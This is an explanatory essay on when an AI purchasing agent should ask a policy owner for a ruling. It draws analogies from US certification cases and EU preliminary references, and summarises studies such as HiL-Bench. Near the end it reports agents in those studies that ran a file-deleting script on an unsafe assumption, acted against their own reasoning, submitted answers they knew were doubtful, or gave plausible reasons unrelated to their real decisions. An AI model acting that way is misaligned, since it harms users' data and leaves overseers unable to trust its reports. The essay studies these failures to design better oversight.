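Complaints about delay are as old as certification in the United States. In *Clay v. Sun Insurance Office*, the 1960 case that drew attention to Florida's certification statute, Justice Black warned in dissent of an "exasperating delay". Justice Douglas, who praised certification in *Lehman Brothers* fourteen years later, also dissented, and worried about making litigants "travel a long, expensive road to obtain justice". The lawsuit lasted from 1957 to 1964. According to the dates in Breland's *Avoiding Rejection* (2024), Florida's court had answered by 1961, so most of the delay arose elsewhere.

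A state court can also keep a question for months and then decline to answer it. The Sixth Circuit's *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance Co* (2018) concerned a $350,000 life insurance policy. Thomas Lindenberg died in January 2013, and the policy named his former wife, Tamarin Lindenberg, as its main beneficiary. The insurer asked her for waivers from other potential claimants, including the couple's children, and she sued. A federal jury in Tennessee found that the insurer had refused in bad faith to pay, and awarded $350,000 for breach of contract, a bad-faith penalty of $87,500, and $3 million in punitive damages.

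A Tennessee statute capped punitive damages at $500,000 or twice the compensatory damages, whichever was greater. Lindenberg's cap was $700,000. She argued that the statute violated the Tennessee Constitution, and the federal trial judge certified two questions to the state's supreme court: whether the cap violated the right to trial by jury, and whether it let the legislature intrude on the powers of the courts.

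About seven months later, in June 2016, the Tennessee Supreme Court declined to answer. It had never ruled on whether Tennessee law allowed punitive damages on top of the bad-faith penalty, and the federal judge had not asked. The court thought it would be "imprudent" to decide whether a cap on those damages was constitutional before that question was settled. In a footnote, it left open what it would do if the federal appeals court later sent both questions together.

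The trial judge then upheld the cap and reduced the punitive damages to $700,000. In December 2018, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one, without certifying any question. The majority followed a state appeals court that had allowed punitive damages in such cases, and so abandoned the Sixth Circuit's own 2012 precedent. It then held that the cap violated the right to trial by jury.

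Judge Larsen, who dissented, would have sent both questions to the Tennessee Supreme Court. Larsen also noticed that in its 2016 refusal, that court described the availability of punitive damages as an issue it had never addressed. The state appeals court had assumed that the Tennessee Supreme Court settled the issue in 1998. The majority therefore relied on an appeals court decision whose main premise the state's highest court had contradicted. An agent should read a refusal as carefully as an answer, because the refusal may show how the owner understands the rule.

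The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the US Supreme Court did not take it up. Meanwhile, another federal judge in Tennessee had certified similar questions to the Tennessee Supreme Court about a different cap, on damages for harm such as pain and suffering. In *McClay v. Airport Management Services, LLC*, decided in February 2020, that court held that the cap violated neither the right to trial by jury nor the separation of powers, and did not unlawfully discriminate against women. In a footnote, it called the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in *Lindenberg* "unpersuasive".

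This was fourteen months after the federal decision. It strongly suggests that the Sixth Circuit guessed wrong, but it isn't a ruling on punitive damages, and the Tennessee judges were divided about the other cap. Breland reports that nearly five years after *Lindenberg*, Tennessee state courts were still applying the cap on punitive damages, while federal courts there could not. A plaintiff with the same verdict as Lindenberg could receive $3 million in federal court and $700,000 in state court.

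### Whether to ask again

The Sixth Circuit's judges disagreed about whether their colleagues should have certified the questions, and gave their reasons in the order denying rehearing, *Lindenberg v. Jackson Nat'l Life Ins. Co.* (2019).

Judge Clay, who had written the majority opinion, defended each panel's freedom to decide. Clay thought the relevant considerations "cannot be reduced to a checklist" and that federal judges have a duty to decide state law when a case requires it. More than three years had passed between the verdict and the appeal, neither party had moved for certification in the appeals court, and Tennessee had already declined once. Clay also knew of several requests that state courts in the region had declined after holding them for up to a year or more.

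Judge Bush wanted a presumption in favour of certifying when the state's highest court has not settled the point, neither party objects, and an earlier decision of the federal court prevents the result the judges want to reach. Bush would have added a similar presumption for unclear questions about a state's constitution. Without firmer standards, Bush argued, litigants can't predict what the court will do, and a wrong guess about state law encourages plaintiffs to pick whichever court treats them better. Even if Tennessee had declined a second time, the federal judges would not have been solely responsible for any mistake.

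Judge Nalbandian pointed out that a federal court's guess about state law does not settle that law, so any later federal court in the region could still certify the same questions. The Fifth Circuit is stricter and requires later judges to keep applying an earlier guess even if they doubt it.

Clay's concern about delay is reasonable, but the earlier refusal was weak evidence that a second request would fail. The Tennessee court had named the missing question, and the Sixth Circuit could have supplied it. Bush's conditions were also easy to check, and when the appeals judges raised certification at the hearing, both sides agreed that it would be appropriate. This suggests that if a policy's owner refuses a request and identifies a defect the agent can fix, the agent should fix it and ask again.

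Nalbandian's point matters most when no answer comes. The agent may have to adopt a reading of "purchase" to keep working, but it should record that reading as its own guess. Otherwise another copy of the agent may find it in the records a month later and take it for a ruling, and nobody will ask the owner again.

### Why state courts decline

State courts have wide freedom to decline questions. Breland found that no state's certification procedure requires its court to explain a refusal, and that most set no deadline for deciding whether to accept a question. Breland then studied Ohio, Nevada and Alabama, the three states that declined most often over two decades, and identified five common reasons for declining. The table pairs each reason with a similar situation in the purchasing example.

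| Why the state court declined | Similar situation in a company | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling precedent has appeared since the request | The head of procurement ruled on subscriptions last week | Apply the ruling |
| Another issue makes the question unnecessary | The department may have no budget for the order | Settle the budget first |
| The case is at an unsuitable stage | The employee has not chosen a vendor | Wait until the order is ready |
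| The court lacks facts or arguments | The message omits the length of the contract | Add the missing fact and resend |
| The question is really one of federal law | The doubt concerns an exclusive contract with another vendor | Ask the legal department |

Breland chose the states with the most refusals, so the list may not be typical of the whole country. It is still useful because every item gives the asking court something to do next. *Lindenberg* fits the second row, although it came from Tennessee, which was not one of the three states.

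Breland proposes changing the model statute that many states follow so that state courts must give reasons for declining a question, meet a deadline, and let the federal court amend its request quickly. The proposal also includes a form of presumption that state courts accept suitable questions. The deadline and the reasons would help an agent even more than a court. A federal judge whose question is declined knows that no answer is coming. If the head of procurement simply doesn't reply, the agent can't tell whether the message is unread, the answer needs thought, or the question seemed too trivial to answer. A company therefore needs a rule for what the agent should do when no reply comes, as well as for when it should ask.

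### Searching and working during the wait

An agent that has asked a question can also keep looking for the answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues model several agents that can ask the same person for help, each of which lacks information it needs to finish its task. In their main example, a manager has not said how late a delivery may arrive, but records of earlier orders may contain the limit.

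In each period of the model, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. A task is complete when the agent has finished the work and has the information.

For the purchasing agent, searching the records would mean looking for an earlier ruling on "purchase". Each failed search makes it less likely that there is one to find. Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

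q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 4% after four.

An agent with no other work left has to decide how many searches to try before it asks. Wang and colleagues call this number its asking threshold, so here the term refers to failed searches and not to a level of confidence. They give an example with the probabilities above, in which the person is available half the time. A period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The threshold then depends on what it costs to interrupt the person with a question:

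| Cost of sending the question | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

After asking, the agent should go on searching whenever the person is unavailable, as long as

q(k) × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period ÷ availability) > cost of a search

The part in brackets is the person's time in answering plus the expected wait, both of which a successful search would save. In the example it is 1 + 1 ÷ 0.5, or 3. After four failures, another search saves 0.13 on average and takes 0.1, so it is worth making. After five, it saves only 0.07, so the agent should stop. The effort of sending the question no longer matters, because the agent has already sent it.

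An agent with other work to do often has more reason to ask early, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching takes time away from that work. Wang and colleagues show this with a case in which the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and one search shows for certain whether they do. The penalty for sending a question is now 1, and the other penalties stay the same. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask at once. If the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent works, and if not, the agent searches. Under this approach, the person has to answer 75% of the time.

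With these values, the extra work changes the agent's first step only if the chance that the answer is in the records is between 42% and 52.5%. But when agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work increased the best number of answers to get from the person in at least 88% of the settings tested.

Asking early also makes more sense if the agent can withdraw the question. The agent can then keep searching after it asks, and if it finds an old ruling on Wednesday, it can cancel the question it sent on Tuesday. In the example with one unit of work, the option to withdraw lowers the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. The person answers more often, but the benefit of finishing sooner outweighs the extra answers. A company that judged its agents only by how few questions they sent would miss this benefit.

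### Sharing one person's attention

When several questions wait for the same person, it is tempting to give each one a priority score and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone always gives the best order. Their example has three tasks, and the person is always available:

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
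|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A while B's agent searches. The expected total cost is 6.10, slightly below the 6.135 for answering B first. Adding C reverses the order, even though nothing about A or B has changed. The person should now answer B first, at a cost of 7.36 rather than the 7.65 for answering A first. A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free to deal with C in the next period.

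Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It works out the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share the person. The difference in expected penalty between a pair's plan and its two separate plans measures how much the tasks delay each other. The policy adds up these differences when it chooses what every agent should do next. Suppose two tasks need the person, have no work left, and carry penalties of 4 and 1 per period of delay. The task with the lower penalty goes second. If the person is available half the time, that task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds 2 to the total penalty.

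In simulations of 864 sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the best possible, and never more than 1.87% above. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than searching once and then asking.

These three alternatives are crude. A policy that planned each task well in isolation came within 1.24% of the best cost on average, so with only a few tasks, most of the benefit comes from simply weighing search against asking. Coordination matters more as the queue grows. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 12% lower than that of the policy that ignored the queue.

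Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had to choose suppliers from realistic but misleading documents. The agents made no mistakes, so any difference in cost came from the timing of searches and questions. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11% on average over the policy that ignored the queue, though there were only ten trials and the savings varied widely. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy saved nothing, so an organization whose policy owners reply within minutes doesn't need it.

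The model leaves out much of what makes policy questions hard. In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct, but in practice an earlier ruling may be out of date, and a busy owner may answer a different question from the one the agent asked. The model's agents also never act on a guess. Each answer completes one task, whereas a ruling on "purchase" would release every subscription waiting for it. A question holding up forty orders should usually go ahead of one holding up a single urgent order, even if none of the forty is urgent.

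### The choices open to the purchasing agent

While it waits for a ruling, the agent can pause, do work that the ruling won't affect, take an easily reversed step that both readings allow, or act on its best guess and flag the order for correction.

The agent loses nothing by holding back the order until Thursday afternoon. In the meantime, it can check the department's budget, start the vendor's security review, fill in the order form and search again for an earlier ruling. It can also ask the vendor to hold the price for another week or to add a 30-day right to cancel. Asking for the right to cancel may be the most useful step, because it could make an otherwise irreversible order reversible.

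On Thursday at 3 p.m. there is still no answer, and the agent has to choose. Suppose it is 80% sure each payment counts separately, and its estimates are well calibrated. Suppose also that the price will rise by $50 a month, or $600 over the year, if it doesn't order. As before, an unnecessary second quote wastes $80, and skipping a required one costs $200. Cancelling an order costs $50 in staff time. The table compares each choice with what the company would have paid if the ruling had arrived in time.

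| Choice on Thursday | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|
| Pause and lose the price | $600 |
| Get a second quote, then order | 80% × $80 = $64 |
| Order with no right to cancel | 20% × $200 = $40 |
| Buy one month at $480 while the vendor holds the annual price | $30 |
| Order with 30 days to cancel, and flag it | 20% × $50 = $10 |

Pausing is by far the most harmful option here, even though it seems cautious. If an agent always pauses until it hears back, the employee's department bears the consequences when the owner doesn't reply.

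Buying a single month of the software is the reversible step. It costs $480 and commits the company to nothing more, so neither reading requires a second quote. The employee gets the software while the question stays open. But the agent should do this only once or twice. If it bought single months all year, it would spend more than $5,000 on one quote and settle the question in practice.

Ordering with a right to cancel is different, because the agent acts on one reading and may turn out to be wrong. Courts also take provisional steps that they can revise later, such as suspending the demand for customs duty in *Foto-Frost*. The purchasing agent needs the same safeguard, so its note on the order should look something like this:

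> I placed the order on one quote because I read "purchase" as each payment. The head of procurement has not yet answered the question I asked on Tuesday. We can cancel free of charge until the 14th. I will check for an answer on the 9th and, if there is still no answer, get a second quote then.

The last sentence matters because the $10 estimate assumes that a ruling arrives within 30 days and that somebody acts on it. If there were an even chance that nothing happened before the deadline, the expected cost would rise to $25, since half the time a mistake would cost the full $200. By choosing again on the 9th, the agent avoids becoming committed by default to something nobody approved.

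Ordering with no right to cancel has an expected loss of only $40 on these figures, less than the cost of collecting a second quote. But if non-refundable payments are on the company's list of steps the agent must ask about, the agent may not order this way, however good the odds look. It would buy the single month if the vendor holds the annual price, and otherwise collect the second quote. If no second quote were available in time, the agent would have to let the price lapse, and the company would lose $600 to avoid an expected loss of $40. Whoever writes the list should expect such cases and name somebody who can answer when the owner doesn't.

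### A rule for silence

The company should decide in advance how long the agent waits, whom it asks next and what it does if nobody replies. For the two-quote policy, the agent might send a reminder after one day, ask the deputy after two days, and then act provisionally on any order it can cancel. For a policy on safety or medical records, the last step would instead be to take no action and tell the employee why.

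The agent should never treat silence as approval, because it can't tell whether the head of procurement has agreed or just hasn't read the question. If silence counted as consent, the agent would also have an incentive to ask when the head of procurement was least likely to reply. The agent should record unanswered questions separately from answered and refused ones, so that the head of procurement can see how many orders were based on guesses.

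At 40 affected orders a year, about ten provisional orders will depend on a question that waits three months. If each order's note refers to the same open question, the head of procurement sees one question with ten orders attached and can judge how urgent it has become. The agent can also use this list to act on a late answer. If the head of procurement rules in the third month that the total counts, the agent can get second quotes for the orders it can still cancel and report the others as purchases that broke the policy.

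## Checking the decisions not to ask

When the purchasing agent asks the head of procurement what "purchase" means, the question and answer stay on file, but when it decides not to ask, the only record is the order. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent had a good reason not to ask or never noticed that the meaning was in doubt. A court can cause the same problem by dismissing a case in a few standard sentences, and in March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch court that had been doing so in thousands of cases.

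### The Dutch summary judgments

A Moroccan man whose wife and children are Dutch nationals applied for a Dutch residence permit. The authorities refused because he already held a Spanish one. A district court dismissed his challenge, holding that he had to show his children had no right to live in Spain and could not obtain one. He appealed to the Council of State, whose decisions in immigration cases are final. He argued that Dutch courts disagreed about this burden of proof, and asked the judges to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

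The Dutch Council of State thought the Court of Justice of the European Union had already answered the question of EU law raised in an immigration appeal. Dutch law lets the Council dismiss such appeals with a standard text, which states that the appeal fails, that this needs no further explanation, and that the case raises no question of wider legal importance. The text doesn't mention the duty to refer. The judges were unsure whether they could still use it when a party had raised a point of EU law, so they referred that question instead, and the Court answered it in *Remling* (2026).

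The Dutch judges had practical reasons for wanting to keep the standard text. Their immigration chamber decided 11,047 appeals on the merits from 2020 to 2023 and gave only summary reasons in 85% of them (about 9,400). Many parties asked for a reference, some without saying why, and explaining each refusal would take time. The judges added that they examined every appeal in full, even if the judgment didn't show it.

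*Interview met Nico Verheij* (2024), a conversation with a member of the court, supports that last point. A memo sets out the grounds for each summary judgment. When many appeals raise the same issue, the court first gives a full ruling, then issues short judgments that cite it, and gradually drops the citation. The court therefore had reasons that people who read only the judgment could not see.

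On 24 March 2026, the Grand Chamber, a panel of thirteen judges, held that a court of last instance that decides not to refer a question must explain "specifically and concretely" why one of the three CILFIT exceptions applies. Its judgment may still be short, but it can't just state that the case meets the national conditions for a summary judgment.

The duty arises as soon as a party relies on EU law, even if no one has asked for a reference. It also arises when no party relies on EU law, if the national court has the power or the obligation to raise the point itself. The Court of Justice reasoned that a reference is a dialogue between courts, which a national court can start without the parties.

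The judges left national courts of last instance one shortcut, which is to expressly adopt the lower court's reasons if that court explained which exception applied. It won't be available for every summary judgment, because the Dutch judges acknowledged that they could issue one even when the lower court had ignored a request for a reference. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ*, expects the ruling to add noticeably to the work of supreme courts with heavy caseloads.

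### How much explanation each exception needs

How much a court must write depends on the exception it relies on. If the question is irrelevant, a brief explanation will generally do. If the Court of Justice has already settled the point, a citation is often enough.

Acte clair generally requires the fullest reasons. The national court must say why it is convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to other last-instance courts and to the Court of Justice, but it doesn't have to show in detail that those courts would interpret the law the same way. Without that limit, the judgment would have brought back the impossible checklist that Bobek criticized.

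This scale matches how easily a reader can check each claim. A reader can look up a cited judgment, but can test a claim that something is obvious only by examining the arguments for it.

*The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)* points out that the Court of Justice did not define "specific and concrete". It also contrasts the judgment with the opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta, who thought the parties must be able to understand why an exception applied, not just which one. The difference seems small, since the Court also requires reasons why the exception applies. The paper predicts that courts will explain their refusals better but won't refer more questions. That is plausible, but a judge who has to write out the argument for refusing may notice that it doesn't work and refer the question.

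### The human rights cases

A litigant whose request for a reference fails can't appeal to the Court of Justice, but can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, a non-EU court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair trial.

*Dhahbi v. Italy* (2014) concerned a social security dispute that Italy's Court of Cassation had decided without making a reference. Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* mentions that the same court had sent the CILFIT question to Luxembourg. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2014), the Strasbourg judges found that the Italian judgment neither mentioned Dhahbi's request for a reference nor gave a reason for refusing it. They held that Italy had violated Article 6.

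A German court did slightly more in the case behind the European Court of Human Rights' *Gondert v. Germany* (2025). Heinz-Günter Gondert, a retired partner in a British law firm, received three years of pension payments, while partners born after April 1950 received five. He sued for age discrimination, claiming at least £552,000, and won at first but lost on appeal. He then asked Germany's Federal Court of Justice to refer four questions to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The German court refused to hear a further appeal and wrote only that it had "also examined the question of an obligation to refer the matter".

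The German government later argued that the questions had been irrelevant, but the Strasbourg judges found nothing in the German court's decision to suggest that it had relied on that exception. The judges recognized the pressure of high caseloads and did not ask for detailed reasons. They held, however, that a refusal to refer must at least indicate which CILFIT exception it rests on.

This protection applies only if the litigant asked for a reference, because Article 6 protects a party's right to a reply. ACA-Europe's *Flash News* reports Gondert's case together with that of De Simone, another litigant in Germany, whose complaint failed. De Simone had not expressly requested a reference. The EU duty to refer protects the uniformity of the law and applies even without a request. A company needs its agent to follow a duty like the EU one, since employees rarely ask for a ruling.

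The European Court of Human Rights also doesn't check whether a court's reason was correct. Its case-law summary, *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal*, explains that errors in interpreting EU law are outside the Court's task. The summary lists seven violations between 2014 and 2025, all for missing reasons. Naming the wrong exception with a passable explanation would probably not be a violation.

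### Weak sanctions and fearful judges

Gondert received €3,000 and another €2,000 for costs, almost twelve years after he first sued. Other remedies are hard to use. In *Köbler v Austria* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a state can owe compensation when its last-instance court breaks EU law, and that a failure to refer counts towards liability. But the breach has to be manifest, and Köbler lost although the Austrian court had misread EU law. In *When National Courts Say No* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Peter Hilpold calls such claims "more theoretical than practical". The European Commission can also take a member state to court over a refusal to refer, but Hilpold counts only two such cases, one against France and one against the United Kingdom.

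Hilpold worries that courts will now cite CILFIT more carefully without applying it any better, because nobody systematically checks their reasons. An agent could just as easily learn to give a plausible-sounding reason for every decision not to ask.

Harsh sanctions can push judges to ask for a ruling even when they think they know the answer, as a case about a fuel warehouse showed. Italian authorities suspended the licence of Centro Petroli Roma, and the company argued that the national conditions for the licence conflicted with an EU directive. Italy's Council of State thought they were compatible but still made a reference to the Court of Justice, asking how to apply acte clair. The Court explained this in 2022 without interpreting the directive. The company asked again for a reference, and the Italian judges, who could be personally liable under national law if they refused, made a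 second one.

In its judgment of 11 June 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that judges may be personally liable only in exceptional cases, such as a serious violation of the law or arbitrary conduct. Judges who give reasons for refusing a reference can't be liable merely because they refused. The judgment repeats *Remling* on the reasons themselves and adds this protection for judges, which removes a motive to refer questions they consider clear.

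A company should treat its agent in a similar way. If its training or instructions penalize the agent whenever it fails to ask a question that turns out to have mattered, the agent will start asking about trivial matters. It makes more sense to fault the agent for giving no reason or a careless one for not asking, and to use its well-argued mistakes to find where the policy is unclear.

### A log entry for the agent

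*Remling*'s scale is easy to turn into a log. The table lists the reason the agent should record for each ground, with examples from the two-quote rule. The examples assume that on 3 March the head of procurement ruled that a subscription counts at its total committed price, except in the fourth and fifth rows, where the ruling makes no difference.

| Ground for not asking | What to record | Example |
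|---|---|---|
| The answer would not change the action | The fact that makes it irrelevant | "We have two quotes, so I place the order on either reading." |
| The owner has answered the same question | A link to the ruling | "Twelve-month phone contract. See ruling of 3 March." |
| A ruling covers the point, but the case differs | The link, and why the difference doesn't matter | "Photocopier lease. The ruling of 3 March is about subscriptions, but a lease also commits us to a fixed total." |
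| Only one reading is plausible | The best rival reading, and why the owner and other buyers would reject it | "Software for $20,000, paid once. 'Purchases' could mean physical goods only, but marketing and engineering both apply the rule to software." |
| A question would cost more than a likely mistake | The probability, the costs and the number of orders affected | "Clause found in this contract only. 80% sure. Expected loss $40, question $50." |

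EU law has no equivalent of the last row, because a court can't refuse to make a reference on the grounds of cost. A company that lets its agent use a cost threshold needs a record of the figures to check whether the agent applied the threshold properly.

Before any ruling exists, the $450-a-month subscription with one quote on file fits none of these grounds. An agent that wanted to order without asking would have to claim that only one reading was plausible, and write something like this:

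> I compared the monthly payment of $450 with the $5,000 limit. The rule could also refer to the year's total of $5,400, since a vendor could otherwise avoid it by billing monthly. The head of procurement and other buyers would reject that reading because

The agent can't honestly finish the last sentence. Finance's habit of listing each card charge as a purchase supports the monthly reading, but it doesn't show that nobody could accept the other reading. Since the agent has to write the entry before the order goes out, it still has time to ask.

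An entry such as "policy checked" would be no better than the German court's sentence in *Gondert*. The agent may point to an earlier entry for a similar order if that entry contains a reason, just as a last-instance court may adopt a lower court's grounds. It also shouldn't copy the Dutch habit of dropping the citation once an answer becomes routine, because adding a link takes almost no effort.

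An agent that never notices the second meaning of "purchase" will not explain in the log why it didn't ask, and no scale of reasons can fill that gap. For every order under the policy, the agent should therefore record which amount it compared with the limit and which other amounts the contract contains. A reviewer who sees "$450 monthly payment; contract total $5,400" can see the ambiguity even if the agent missed it.

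### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A language model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its decision. The legal expert who reviewed models' contradictory answers to the same legal questions found no unsound analysis in them. A sound argument in the log is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted. Judges who examine only the CILFIT conditions that suit their conclusion also raise the suspicion that their stated reasons had little to do with their decision.

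Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer in *Just Do It!?*. Thirty of the tasks were ambiguous or left out necessary details. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies up a folder, and the folder contained two scripts. Agents often chose a script by its name without reading it, and that script deleted every file. On average, the models set out to act on an unsafe assumption in 74% of these thirty tasks and completed the action in 43%.

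When the researchers read the records of these runs, they found cases where an agent's actions departed from its own reasoning, and others where an agent's only justification for a harmful step was that the user had requested it. They did not measure how common these patterns are, and the models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are now old.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* analyzes 20 failures on its database tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In nine of them, the model had correctly noted in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. The same thing happened in eight of 20 failures when it had a tool for asking a person. Someone who saw only the submitted answers would not have known about the doubt, so a company should keep the agent's working notes as well as its log entries.

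Neither study tested whether an agent's stated reason for not seeking a ruling was its real one. A company can test this by changing the fact the agent cited. If the agent says it didn't ask because two quotes were on file, the company can rerun the order with one quote. If the agent still doesn't ask, having two quotes probably wasn't the reason. The company needs to repeat the test several times because a model may decide differently from one run to the next.

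Many of an agent's reasons for not asking are useful even if it thought of them after deciding. A reviewer can check whether two quotes exist, or whether the ruling of 3 March covers phone contracts, without knowing how the agent reasoned. The claim that only one reading is plausible gives a reviewer much less to check, so entries that rely on it need the most attention.

### Measuring whether agents ask

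*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* directly tests whether agents notice that they need to ask. Half of its 300 tasks involve software engineering and half involve writing database queries. The researchers took tasks that leading models could already solve and removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each. They call these gaps blockers, and there are 1,131 in total.

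In 42% of blockers, a required value is missing. For example, a query must count "quick pit stops", but no cutoff time is given. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions. The answer is nowhere in the files and is too specific to guess. Without help, the reference models could complete a task at most 5% of the time.

An agent usually has to start work before it can see what is missing. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 11% of the blockers when it had only the task description and 61% when it also had access to the database. Similarly, a purchasing agent will see nothing odd about "$450 a month" until it opens the contract.

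The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers. It returns the missing information if the question targets one of them, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The researchers then calculate:

- Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked
- Recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

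Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent can't raise its score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

With all the information supplied, the four models in the main experiment completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they completed 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks. The table gives combined results for a wider selection of models.

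| Model | Tasks completed | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex seldom noticed a gap and worked confidently from false beliefs. When asked to find "mentorship badges", for example, GPT-5.4 searched for any badge. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed that something was wrong but explored at length without resolving it. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad questions, averaging 6.6 per database task, and only about a third were relevant. An agent that misses the second meaning of "purchase" needs help noticing it, while one that notices the problem and orders anyway needs a rule that stops the order.

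### Training agents to ask, and later results

The researchers also trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a numerical reward. Each question that targeted a blocker added 0.3 points to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of each task, the model received up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found.

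Training improved precision, recall and the number of completed tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also became better at asking in software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. Each test used only 30 tasks the model had not trained on, so this is early evidence that asking is a general skill.

The reward builds in an assumption about how burdensome questions are. Even without the final bonus, a question earns points on average if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. That threshold may suit a programmer who is happy to answer, but it is probably too low for a head of procurement who takes questions from forty agents. A company that trained its own agent would have to set the penalty according to the actual burden on its staff.

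Newer models complete far more of the tasks. By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3%. These figures appear to be completion rates, since the leaderboard's figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex almost match the completion rates in the original paper. Part of the rise may come from changes in the testing, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 24% to 38% although the model was the same, but the best scores are now double that 38%.

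A high completion rate shows that a model found the gaps, because no task can succeed while a blocker remains, but it doesn't show how many needless questions the model asked. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning problems, such as assigning nurses to shifts. The agent could question an operator that held both facts that would change the best plan and similar-sounding facts that wouldn't. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. This small difference suggests that the models don't reliably work out whether an answer would change their action.

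Zhou also found that when an agent had proposed a wrong plan, 43% of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Results from *HiL-Bench*, where a well-aimed question always gets a complete answer, may therefore overstate how well agents would work with real policy owners.

A company also needs to separate requests for a ruling from requests for approval, because an agent that asks "can I go ahead?" may not have found an ambiguity. *DelegationBench* (2026) similarly distinguishes asking for permission from asking for information, and checks whether an agent respects a refusal.

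### An audit of 1,000 decisions

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 decisions under the company's policies in a year, and 60 of them are open. A decision is open if two reasonable readings of the policy lead to different actions, no ruling settles the point, and the stakes justify a question. The agent asks 50 questions, each about a different decision, and 40 of them concern open decisions.

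| | Agent asked | Agent did not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly open | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not open | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. Recall is 40 ÷ 60, or about 67%. The F1 score is 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 ÷ (0.80 + 0.67), or about 0.73.

Simple accuracy would be misleading here. The agent chose correctly whether to ask in 970 of 1,000 cases, or 97%, but an agent that never asked would score 94%, because most decisions raise no doubt.

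F1 also ignores what mistakes cost. Suppose another agent asks 150 questions and covers all 60 open decisions. Its precision is 40% and its F1 score only 0.57. But if each question costs $50 and each missed question carries a 20% chance of a $2,000 error, this agent costs $7,500, all of it for questions. The agent with the better F1 score costs $10,500, with $2,500 for questions and $8,000 in expected errors. A company should use F1 to find out what kind of mistakes its agent makes, and use costs to decide which agent to prefer.

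The head of procurement can work out the agent's precision from the inbox, which contains all 50 questions, including the ten needless ones. Recall is harder to work out because the 20 missed questions are scattered among 950 decisions that the head of procurement never saw. *HiL-Bench* could measure recall because it created the gaps itself. The Court of Justice can't measure it, because it rarely learns of cases that national courts should have referred and didn't.

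The only way to estimate recall on real orders is to show the owner some of the decisions the agent did not refer. If the head of procurement reviews a random 100 of the 950 and finds two that were truly open, the estimate is 2% of 950, or 19 missed questions. Recall would then be 40 ÷ (40 + 19), or 68%, close to the true figure.

A sample of 100 can easily give a worse estimate. If it contains one open decision, the estimated recall is 81%, and if it contains four, 51%. There is about an 11% chance that it contains none, which would give an estimate of 100%. The company should combine several samples before it draws conclusions or compares two versions of the agent.

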